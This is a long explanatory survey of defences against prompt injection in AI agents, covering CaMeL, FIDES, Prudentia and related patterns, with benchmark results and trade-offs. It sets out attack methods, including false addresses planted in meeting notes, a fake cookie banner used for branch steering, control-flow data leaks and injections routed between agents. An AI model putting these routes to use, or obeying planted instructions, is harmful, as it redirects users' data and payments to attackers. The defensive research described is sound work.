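Such an agent loses the ability to adapt, even when nobody is attacking it. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and finds that the service has retired the address it planned to use. The new address is in the documentation, but the plan did not include reading the documentation, so the agent can only repeat the failed call.

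*Map-reduce*, named after a method for splitting large computations across many machines, suits jobs with many documents. For example, to send this month's invoices to the accounting department, the agent gives each file to a separate quarantined model, which answers only whether the file is an invoice. The agent then emails the files identified as invoices. Malicious text in a file can cause that file to be sent, as a fake invoice could, but it cannot affect how the agent treats any other file. The model that writes the email must attach the files without reading them, or the malicious text would reach a model with tools.

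Because each model sees only one file, the agent does poorly at tasks that require comparing files. It would not detect that two invoices charge for the same delivery unless the developer had thought to extract the delivery numbers.

In the *code-then-execute* pattern, which CaMeL uses, the planner writes a whole program before anything runs. A program can repeat steps and choose between them, so it can handle requests that a simple list of steps cannot. For example, if a user asks the agent to tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday, the planner doesn't know in advance who they are or how many emails to send. The program can find the people who write to the user most often and email each of them. An injection cannot add a line to the program, but it can change the data the program works on, so an outsider who sent enough emails might be counted as a regular collaborator. The agent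 also cannot respond to unexpected events by writing a new program based on what it has read.

The last pattern, *context-minimization*, deletes text once it is no longer needed. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search, the software removes the customer's message, and the model writes its answer from the search results alone. This mostly protects the company from its users, though it also helps if an honest user has pasted in text from a malicious web page. The chatbot can no longer respond to anything in the message that was left out of the search.

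Willison was "slightly confused" by this pattern, and how well it works depends on what remains after the deletion. In a medical example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the software deletes the patient's message but keeps the model's summary of the symptoms, which can still contain an injection. A stricter version deletes the summary too, so the answer cannot take into account anything the patient said.

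### The case against general-purpose agents

By design, all six patterns stop an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this necessary because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" as long as agents and their defenses rely on the current kind of language model.

This view comes from examining the alternatives. Training and attack detectors are both probabilistic defenses. Image recognition is a discouraging precedent, because researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to a picture can fool a classifier, and they still have no complete solution. Asking a person to confirm each action works in theory, but tired people approve unsafe actions.

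The remaining option is to design the whole system so that it stays secure even when an attacker controls the model. The developer has to know in advance which actions could cause harm and keep untrusted text from influencing them. This is feasible for a hotel-booking assistant but much harder for an agent that can run any code for any purpose.

The claim is a judgement, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present it as one. It concerns guarantees, so the low attack success rates that OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported for their newest models do not refute it. It also allows for a secure agent that handles many subjects. A code-then-execute assistant could accept any request that its planner can turn into a program beforehand, but it could not change its plan in response to what it reads.

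Xiang and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, think that gives up too much. They agree that a complete guarantee is out of reach for general-purpose agents, but want to keep them general. A programmer fixing a failed test has to see why it failed before deciding what to do next, and each fix can cause a new failure that nobody could have listed in advance. They would therefore let the agent revise its plan, but have a separate model judge each proposed change. That model would see a structured description of the change and none of the raw text that prompted it.

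They aim to make attacks harder, and note that companies still employ human assistants who sometimes fall for a good phishing email. This is a reasonable standard where mistakes are easy to undo, as when an agent edits a copy of some code that a person will review. It is harder to accept for an agent that can read someone's password-reset emails, because a single successful attack may be enough.

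### An email assistant and a coding agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to ten imagined products. Two of them show how differently the trade-off can turn out.

An email and calendar assistant can ask the user to confirm each message before sending it. This is easy on a desktop computer, where the user can read the draft, but much more awkward on a smartwatch or through a voice interface. Even a careful user can miss an attack, because a hijacked model can hide stolen data in invisible characters.

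Plan-then-execute and the Dual LLM pattern both limit what the assistant does, but they leave an attacker some control over what it writes. Suppose the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with information the sender wants from other recent emails. Plan-then-execute stops an attacker from adding steps, but the plan has to include a mailbox search, so a planted instruction can get the assistant to search for something sensitive and hide it in the reply. With the Dual LLM pattern, the quarantined model writes the reply, so an attacker can tamper with the text or use it to send instructions to the user's coworkers.

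Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness under these designs, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. That seems optimistic, given how easily the to-do list request runs into trouble. AgentDojo, the usual benchmark, does little to settle this. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), only 6 of its 97 tasks need the agent to change its plan, so a defense can look both secure and useful by sticking to its first plan. *Trident* (2026), using a broader definition, counts 20 tasks that depend on the data the agent finds. It also introduces a benchmark in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to the untrusted content, as Julia's email does.

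The choice is starker for a coding agent that reads online documentation and installs software packages. Confirming every sensitive step would defeat the purpose of automating the work. An attacker can also get around confirmation by having the hijacked agent mention a malicious package in the code, which the programmer may then install when the program fails to run. Restricting the agent to trusted sources is safer but rules out much of what programmers look up.

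The safest option that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider is a strict version of the Dual LLM pattern. A quarantined model reads a package's documentation and reduces it to a formal list of functions, with each name limited to, for example, 30 characters. The coding agent loses the documentation's explanations and examples. Willison wondered whether even 30 characters might be too many, and suggested that an attacker could name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`. That name is 29 characters long and alludes to `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files.

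In a later experiment, Jacob and colleagues built a bug-fixing agent whose quarantined model could report only the type of bug and its likely location in the code, using numbers and fixed choices. This restriction reduced the success rate of the attack they tested from 98.9% to zero, but it also reduced the share of bugs fixed from 68.3% to 45.0%.

Hu and colleagues instead allowed hints of up to 100 characters in ordinary language and used another model to screen them for attacks. Their agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about as many as the undefended one, at roughly twice the cost. All the standard attacks failed, but 11 of the 232 attacks they designed specifically for the system succeeded. None of those 11 worked again when retried five times, so luck played a part, but an attacker who can file many bug reports gets many chances. Allowing these hints lets the agent fix more bugs but makes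 a deterministic defense probabilistic.

### From most to least tool-like

The six designs differ mainly in who decides the agent's steps and when. The table lists them by how much they leave the model to decide, from least to most.

| Design | Who settles the steps, and when | What untrusted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The developer writes every action, and the model picks | Nothing the model does, because it never reads results |
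| Context-minimization | The developer sets the sequence, and the model fills in the search | The search, if the user pasted the text in |
| Map-reduce | Usually the developer, with the same check for every document | How the agent treats that one document |
| Plan-then-execute | The model, in a list it writes before reading anything | The content of the planned actions |
| Code-then-execute | The model, in a program with loops and choices | The data the program handles, and sometimes which branch it takes |
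| Dual LLM | The model, one step at a time, without seeing the text | The contents of the variables, and any choice from a fixed list |

The middle of the order is debatable, because a developer can build a loose version of one pattern or a strict version of another. The Dual LLM pattern comes last because its privileged model can keep choosing steps throughout the task. That does not make it the least secure, because it hides all untrusted text from that model. In a basic plan-then-execute agent, the same model may make the plan and later read a hostile email.

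All six designs are agents by Karnofsky's definition, because software carries out the actions without needing a person's approval. Plan-then-execute and code-then-execute come closest to his idea of a tool in that the full plan exists before anything happens, so a developer could easily show it to the user first, as a map service shows a route. The user would see that the assistant is about to read the calendar and email the boss, but not the text of the email, which is the part an attacker can change, because the assistant has not written it yet.

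## CaMeL, which fixes the program before untrusted data is read

In the Dual LLM pattern, an attacker who cannot change an agent's steps may still be able to change where an email goes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a March 2025 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, described this weakness and proposed a system called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") to fix it.

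In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Under the Dual LLM pattern, the privileged model never reads the notes, so nothing in them can add a step. But the quarantined model has to read them to find the address. If someone has put a false address in the notes, the quarantined model may return it, and the assistant will then send the document to the attacker while following exactly the steps the user asked for. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had not known about this flaw in his design.

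### From a request to a program

CaMeL's planner, which takes the place of the privileged model, turns the user's request into a short program before anything reads the notes. It writes in a restricted version of Python, a language that current models know well. For Bob's document, a simplified program might look like this:

```python
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
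title = ask_quarantined_model("Find the document Bob asked for", notes, Text)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Your document", attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. On the second line, it gives the notes to the quarantined model and accepts only an email address in return. This stops the quarantined model from returning a paragraph of instructions, but it could still return the attacker's address, which is also a valid email address.

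The interpreter therefore attaches a tag, called a capability, to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, a capability records where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values it computed from which others, so an address extracted from untrusted notes is itself untrusted. Suppose the document's sharing settings already give Bob access. The main tags would then be:

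| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that other people can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
| `address` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `document` | The user's drive, under a title taken from the notes | The user and Bob |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the capabilities and allows or denies the call. An email policy might allow a message if the user supplied the address, or if the recipient is already allowed to read everything in it. Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026) describes a similar rule for calendar invitations.

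Bob's real address fails the first condition because it came from the notes, but it passes the second because Bob can already read the document, so the interpreter sends the email. The attacker's address fails both conditions, so the interpreter blocks the email. No model takes part in this check, so instructions in the notes cannot override it.

The record of where the address came from could not by itself have distinguished the real address from the false one, since both came from the notes. Willison describes a simpler policy in which the system sends email only to trusted recipients and asks the user about anyone else. The user would then get the same question for either address and would have to notice if it was the false one.

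The stricter policy can block honest requests as well as attacks. If Bob asked for the document because he can't open it, he won't be on its list of readers, and CaMeL will block the request unless the user steps in. An attacker could also leave the address alone and change the title so that Bob receives the wrong file, and the policy would still allow this if Bob is permitted to read that file.

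The design also has a privacy benefit, because the planner sees only the user's request and the company that hosts it does not need to see the user's documents. Willison notes that extracting values is easier than planning, so the quarantined model could be smaller and run on the user's own computer.

### What the guarantee leaves out

As with any code-then-execute agent, untrusted data cannot add steps to CaMeL's program, though it can affect which branch the program takes. The policies also limit which values can reach each tool. Neither protection checks whether a value is true, so a sentence planted in the meeting notes can still introduce a false claim into a summary of them, such as that Bob approved a budget he never saw.

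The same limit applies to payments, where it can do more harm. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's designers treat this attack as out of scope. Software that tracks only where data came from could stop the attack by refusing all payments based on files, but it would then refuse the user's request too.

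A fixed program can even give an attacker nearly complete control. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on a task in which the user asks the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With the policies switched off, the planner sometimes wrote a program that had a branch for each available tool and selected which branches to run based on the file's contents. An attacker who controlled the file could then use any of those tools without adding a step to the program.

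The interpreter's data tracking also has gaps. Suppose a program sets a variable called `rich` to true, then changes it to false if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the second instruction never runs, so the interpreter never marks `rich` as secret. A later line that sends an email only if `rich` is true would reveal that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this type in CaMeL, and another in the code that calls the planner again after a program fails. Each failure can reveal a little about the data that caused it.

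These leaks undermine the claim of a complete guarantee, but they are hard for an ordinary attacker to use, because the planner would have to write a suitable program without having read the attacker's text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a more practical bug. The released code dropped the untrusted label from values that the quarantined model extracted, although CaMeL's strict mode still blocked every attack in the test.

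The guarantee also covers only a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent delegates to a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of some job applicants, and planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

The planners of the first two agents never saw the planted text. But the coordinating agent's program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the attacker's email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately and keeping the tags attached to the data.

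On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the fix. The fix matters more than that last drop suggests, because all the remaining successes used this route between agents, and an attacker who knew about it could target it. One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without any defense. This reflects the age of the attacks more than the strength of the model, and it makes a zero on this benchmark weaker evidence than it once was.

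### How much work gets done

Aktagon reports the main result of the CaMeL paper as 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed with security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That would be a modest loss, but other researchers later measured much lower completion rates.

Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, running each model three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with no attacks present. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with each model. With the policies off but the program still fixed in advance, it completed 32 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in AgentDojo but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

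Both groups were promoting rival systems, and *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of CaMeL, so these figures may understate what a well-tuned version could do. Nikolaou and colleagues had less reason to make CaMeL look bad, since they were extending it. They found that CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks when it used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

Their results also help separate two causes of failure. In 22 tasks, the planner wrote a program that did not do what the user wanted, which a better model might fix. CaMeL's policies caused most of the other 26 failures, even though nobody was attacking. A better planner would help less with those, because many of AgentDojo's tasks require the agent to act on information from an outsider. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, built a different system with similar restrictions and saw a comparable fall on AgentDojo's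 Slack tasks. They write, as quoted by Garby and colleagues, that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

One way to recover those tasks is to let the planner make exceptions in advance. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the planner can state in the program that the payment may use details from that file. Garby and colleagues built an agent that does this, and it completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 while still enforcing its policies. Only two attacks succeeded across 1,296 runs under attack with three models. Both replaced a file that the user had told the agent to take payment details from, which such an exception does not prevent.

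The benchmark records a failure when CaMeL blocks an action, but a real product could also ask the user to approve it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the usual comparison unfair, because CaMeL gets no human help while the undefended agent acts as if someone had approved everything it did. The low completion rates therefore partly measure how often CaMeL would have to interrupt its user.

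CaMeL also uses more computation than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task. It depends on a capable planner as well. In tests with MiniMax-M2.7, *MetaPermit* (2026) found that the planner usually wrote the part of the program that gathered information but stopped before finishing the user's task, and an agent that does so little resists attacks partly for that reason.

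### Who writes the policies

Some policies are easy to write, such as CaMeL's rule that a new bank password must come from the user. But Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 policies for the AgentDojo tools that change something or send data, and another 46 tools whose output needs tags. The tags can be harder to define than the policies. For example, a calendar entry's description is trustworthy only if the user wrote it, and who may read it depends on who was invited. AgentDojo simulates a small office, and a real company would have many more tools and exceptions.

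CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to specify the policies and keep them up to date. This worries Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. A policy that is too loose lets attacks through without anyone noticing. One that is too strict leads to so many questions that users approve requests carelessly, a pattern Anthropic later measured in its coding agent. Willison hopes for a product with default policies good enough that most users never have to write their own.

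Even a good set of policies checks only one tool call at a time. A company's security team might want its agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, and to close every incident report it opens. The second requirement is that something eventually happens, so no check on a single call can enforce it.

CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. It converts the program into a simplified map of every order in which the steps could happen, then searches for an order that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends the planner a description of the problem so the planner can try again. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose those programs to illustrate problems that CaMeL's policies cannot express, so the result mainly confirms that the method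 works as intended.

Software can therefore do part of the review that Karnofsky left to a person, and fatigue does not affect it. It cannot check facts known only when the program runs, such as who has access to a file at that moment. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of the 28 AgentDojo policies in advance.

### When the next step depends on the last

Like the Dual LLM pattern, CaMeL works poorly when the agent must read something before it can know what to do. *AgentDyn* tested defenses on 60 tasks that all require the agent to change its plan, for example because a checkout page requires it to log in first. CaMeL was among the defenses whose completion rates fell severely.

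Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same weakness even without policies. On a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. Most failures came from committing to a program too early. In some, one agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, but the program continued unchanged. The planner also needed the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers had to add it to the tools' descriptions.

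The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planners can write branches for more of what might happen, so the loss may keep falling, but they cannot write branches for events that nobody could have predicted.

This approach is hard to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the screen changes after every click. Google has since borrowed from CaMeL for its browsing agent in Chrome. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stricter rule that the planner must write the whole program without seeing the screen. At each stage, a quarantined model describes the screen, and the program runs a yes-or-no check on the description, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The result determines which of the planner's prewritten branches the program follows.

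The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of the steps never ran. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

Foerster and colleagues report that the system kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the figure was 28%. Retrying is reasonable when the task is to change a font, but not when a failed attempt could send the wrong email, because the agent cannot take it back.

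The system also drops CaMeL's policies. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click is only a position on the screen, and the same click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. This allows an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They made an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner. The program already included a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the quarantined model returned the advertisement's position, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. The researchers tried two further defenses, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, and found attacks that defeated each.

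*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a newer system by Nikolić and colleagues that hides only part of the screen. It replaces the untrusted parts of a web page with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page, so the agent can still react to the rest. The agent can also ask a quarantined model about the hidden parts, but the model can answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. This works only if the software correctly identifies which parts of the page an outsider could have written.

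## FIDES and Prudentia, which track labels and measure autonomy

CaMeL struggles when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) proposed FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, and may read untrusted text. After reading such text, the planner needs a person's approval for most consequential actions.

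FIDES uses information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that also underlies CaMeL's capabilities. Software labels data, carries the labels through each step, and checks them before an action.

### How labels combine

Every piece of data in FIDES has a trust label, which is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a list of the people who may read it. When the agent makes something new out of several pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label. It is untrusted if any of its sources was untrusted, and only people who could read every source may read it. For a result *z* made from *x* and *y*:

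readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 article on putting FIDES into products, gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. After reading both emails, the agent drafts a reply to Marco. The reply's permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software won't send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the agent could send the reply on its own. Nobody in the example is an attacker, so reader labels can also catch honest mistakes.

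FIDES cannot determine which passages in the context influenced a language model's output, so it labels the output according to everything in the context. Once the context contains one untrusted email, FIDES treats everything the planner writes as untrusted, including its tool calls.

### Two policies

FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. Kolluri and colleagues, who later built on FIDES, call its two main policies "trusted action" and "permitted flow". Trusted action allows a call only if the planner chose it with nothing untrusted in its context. A developer can also require particular settings in the call, such as the recipient of a payment, to be trusted. Permitted flow allows a call that sends data only if every recipient is already allowed to read that data.

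An action such as changing a password has to satisfy trusted action. Sending an email has to satisfy only one of the two policies, which gives these results:

| What the planner has read | Change a password | Email data to someone who may already read it | Email data to someone new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only trusted text | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Some untrusted text | Needs approval | Allowed | Needs approval |

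The top right cell lets users share private documents with new people. If the planner has read nothing that an outsider could have written, FIDES treats the sharing as the user's idea.

That assumption can fail when a hidden value fills in part of the call. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues applied the trusted action policy to the decision to call a tool and ignored the labels on the values passed to it. That policy would allow an email to the false address in CaMeL's meeting-notes example, because the planner would decide to email Bob without having read the notes. Costa and colleagues also describe the option of requiring a trusted recipient, which would block the email, as CaMeL does.

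### The price of opening a variable

When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's labels with those of the planner's context. If reading the result would make the context's labels stricter, FIDES stores it in a hidden variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so the planner might see the date of an email but not its text.

The planner can pass hidden variables unread to tools or to a quarantined model, as in the Dual LLM pattern. It can also open a variable, but the text then enters its context, which stays untrusted for the rest of the task. After that, the planner can still search, read and answer the user, but it needs approval to change a password or to email private data to someone new. Dongol's proof, described earlier, covers an agent that loses its dangerous tools as soon as it reads untrusted text. FIDES delays the restrictions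 until the planner opens a variable, and leaves the planner to decide whether reading the text justifies them.

For requests like "update my to-do list", where Julia's email might turn out to propose a meeting, the planner doesn't need to open the whole email. It can ask the quarantined model whether the email proposes a meeting, restrict the answer to yes or no, and open only the answer. If the answer is yes, the planner asks for the date, time and guests in another hidden variable and passes that variable to the calendar. The yes or no is still untrusted, because the email's author could have determined it. FIDES therefore records in the label how much information an answer can hold, so that a policy can make an exception for a single bit.

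A single bit can still be wrong. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in web browsing by testing the page-hiding system by Nikolić and colleagues, which relies on restricted answers of this kind. No planted instruction succeeded against it, but attacks that planted false data succeeded 43% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. The test had only six such attacks, but it suggests that developers should reserve the exception for decisions where a wrong answer does little harm.

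Like CaMeL, FIDES tracks only data that moves directly from one place to another, so an outsider who can see which tools the agent uses may be able to infer something about the private data that influenced those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would require banning almost every visible action after the agent has read anything private.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

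Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would complete it whatever the data is. Summarising three emails and sending the summary to a colleague is data-independent, because the calls can refer to the emails and the summary by variable name. A task is *data-dependent* if different data would require different calls, as when the agent should create a calendar entry only if an email asks for a meeting.

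They classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks as data-dependent. That is 20 of the 97 tasks, the same number that *Trident* reports. An agent that never opens a variable should be able to do the other 77, provided it has a quarantined model for work such as summarising.

In tests with OpenAI's o1, an undefended agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across AgentDojo's four areas. FIDES completed 61% with its policies turned on. A basic agent with the same policies but no hidden variables completed 44%, because nearly everything it read made its context untrusted.

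With the policy checks on, no attack really succeeded, although the benchmark wrongly counted as successes a few that the checks had blocked or that did no harm. With the checks off and GPT-4o as the model, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against an undefended agent. Without the checks, the planner could open a variable and then follow instructions inside it. The security guarantee therefore comes from the checks, and the hidden variables mostly keep the agent useful.

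The perfect score is also partly due to how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. AgentDojo has none, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. No attack could therefore arrive through a field they had wrongly marked as trusted. The result shows that the policies work when the labels are right, but not how often labels would be right in practice.

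### Counting approvals

The fall from 84% to 61% is large, but Kolluri and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the comparison leaves out the main benefit of a deterministic defense, which is that it can give an agent more autonomy. Many agents already ask for approval before consequential actions because their software can't determine which ones are safe. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for instance, reads files freely but asks before other tool calls. With labels, software can establish that some of those actions comply with the policies and ask only about the rest.

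This fits Karnofsky's proposal, since he expected developers to drop some reviews over time. A label check gives them a rule for deciding whether each action needs review.

To measure the benefit, Kolluri and colleagues count the tool calls in each task that fail the policy check. Let *v*ᵢ be that number for task *i*, out of *n* tasks. For an agent without labels, every consequential call counts as a failure, because the software cannot show that any of them is safe. The *human-in-the-loop load* is the total number of approvals needed in the tasks that the agent completes:

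load = Σ *v*ᵢ, summed over completed tasks

*TCR@k* is the task completion rate when a person will approve at most *k* actions per task:

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes two without failing a check, completes another after a person approves two actions, and never finishes the last. Its load is 2. Its TCR@0 and TCR@1 are both 50%, and its TCR@2 is 75%. More approvals would not help, so its TCR@∞ is also 75%.

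Earlier papers had compared the defended agent's TCR@0 with the undefended agent's TCR@∞, the same unequal comparison already described for CaMeL. The table shows all three measures for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo. Prudentia is the agent Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES.

| Agent | Load | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 48.2 | 24.3% | 62.5% |
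| Basic agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% | 62.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 64.3% |
| Prudentia | 16.4 | 59.1% | 69.8% |

Under the older method, FIDES would be 12 percentage points behind the basic agent, at 50.1% to 62.5%. But when neither agent is allowed any approvals, FIDES is ahead by 26 points, and with unlimited approvals the two are about even. Adding labels alone cuts the number of approvals the basic agent needs by a third, without changing how many tasks it completes.

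Whether this comparison is fair depends on what the developer would do without FIDES. A company that would have asked for approval of every consequential action gains autonomy, while one that would have trusted the model's training and asked for no approvals loses those 12 points but gains security.

The loads are also small, so few users would notice the difference between them. The basic agent needed 48 approvals for about 61 completed tasks, or less than one per task, because AgentDojo's tasks are short. The load also leaves out failed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing the tasks that need the most approvals. The figure therefore means little without the completion rate.

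### One endorsement or ten approvals

FIDES's planner is not given the policies, so it may open a variable without any warning that doing so will block an action it needs later. Prudentia's planner gets each tool's policy in the tool's description and tracks the label on its own context. Before it opens a variable, it must state why it needs to and which tool calls will follow. Prudentia still uses FIDES's policy checks, which run in ordinary software, so a bad plan leads to unnecessary approvals but does not bypass the policies.

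Prudentia also adds a way for the planner to ask the user to *endorse* the text in a variable before the planner opens it. If the user agrees, Prudentia relabels the text as trusted, and the planner can read it without losing any permissions.

Kolluri and colleagues describe an email containing a ten-item to-do list, where each item requires a consequential action. If the planner opens the email without endorsement, the user has to approve all ten actions separately, whereas endorsing the email takes one decision. An endorsement is wasted if no consequential action follows, so the planner has to plan ahead. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted a summary of some appointments and a link from an email. Prudentia's planner determined that it only had to report what it found, so it opened the text without endorsement and finished without asking the user anything.

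Replacing ten approvals with one endorsement is less secure if the email is malicious. Suppose the seventh item says to send last month's invoices to a new auditor, at an address the attacker controls. With separate approvals, the user is asked about sending the invoices and can refuse while allowing the other nine actions. After an endorsement, Prudentia treats the malicious email as trusted and doesn't ask, because a trusted context is enough on its own to permit sending private data to someone new. One mistaken endorsement therefore removes both protections. The endorsement also isn't limited to the ten items, so a hidden line in the email could ask for an eleventh action using any tool the agent has.

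Ten approvals have their own weakness, because someone who has already clicked "yes" six times may click it again out of habit. Which method is safer depends on whether people are better at judging one piece of text or ten concrete actions. Kolluri and colleagues did not test this, since they counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would stop any malicious action.

Prudentia does not allow a similar shortcut for private data. The user cannot clear a document for general release, because whether it should be shared depends on the situation, and approving individual calls captures that better. The same reasoning seems to apply to endorsement. A user may reasonably trust Julia's email as a source of to-do items but not as a reason to send an invoice. An endorsement that covered only the calendar and the to-do list would keep most of the saving and remove the worst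 outcome.

### How much the planner matters

Prudentia's advantage varies with the model. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES, with a load of 19.2 against 36.8. Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

With GPT-5, the strongest model tested, Prudentia's load was 7.3 and FIDES's was 41.3. Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks with no approvals, about the same as the basic agent's 72.3% with unlimited approvals, so security no longer reduced GPT-5's task completion on this benchmark.

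The order reversed with GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it acts. FIDES completed 50.3% of tasks without approvals, while Prudentia completed 42.5% and had three times the load. Planning around the policies seems to require a model that can think several steps ahead.

Prudentia also takes more computation. With GPT-4o, it cost 4 to 6 cents per task, compared with about 1 cent or less for the basic agent with labels. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost, and a few cents may be worth paying to spare someone an interruption.

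### Browsing the web

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses copies of Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab. Attackers plant instructions in forum posts and reports of software problems. Depending on the model, the attacks diverted the basic agent from its task in 15% to 29% of GitLab tests and 36% to 61% of Reddit tests. The basic agent also needed one to four approvals per task on average, because almost every click might be consequential.

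No attack succeeded against Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. With every model, it completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent, probably because the planted instructions never reached the planner.

These results are less impressive than they look, because they show only that hiding text works when the agent doesn't need to read it. WASP has just two legitimate tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. Neither depends on the content of the untrusted text, so the planner never needs to open a variable. Kolluri and colleagues note that FIDES does about as well on WASP.

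Zverev and colleagues, several of them from the same Microsoft group, later built a harder test with 28 linked websites and 56 legitimate tasks. Of these tasks, 15 are data-dependent and 22 require moving information between sites. They assumed a worst-case attacker, so when a planted instruction reached the main model, the test replaced the model's next actions with ones the attacker had chosen.

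Their system, SPIDES, applies FIDES's approach to web pages. It blocked every attack and completed 67% to 86% of the tasks with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. It completed at least 92% of the data-dependent tasks. But it needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, while Prudentia needed none on WASP. Under these policies, an agent that has to read untrusted text can still complete most tasks if a person is available to approve its actions.

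### Labels, tools and the person who approves

The guarantees depend on correct labels, and some content is easy to mislabel. Microsoft has worked with GitHub to label what agents read there. Content from public repositories is labeled untrusted, and content from private ones is labeled trusted and private. This blocks a known attack in which a stranger posts a problem report on a public project and asks the agent to add information from a private one, because an agent that has read both cannot post publicly. However, employees also copy outside text into private repositories. If someone pastes in a customer's bug report, it is labeled trusted, and an instruction hidden in it could lead the agent to publish private code without asking first.

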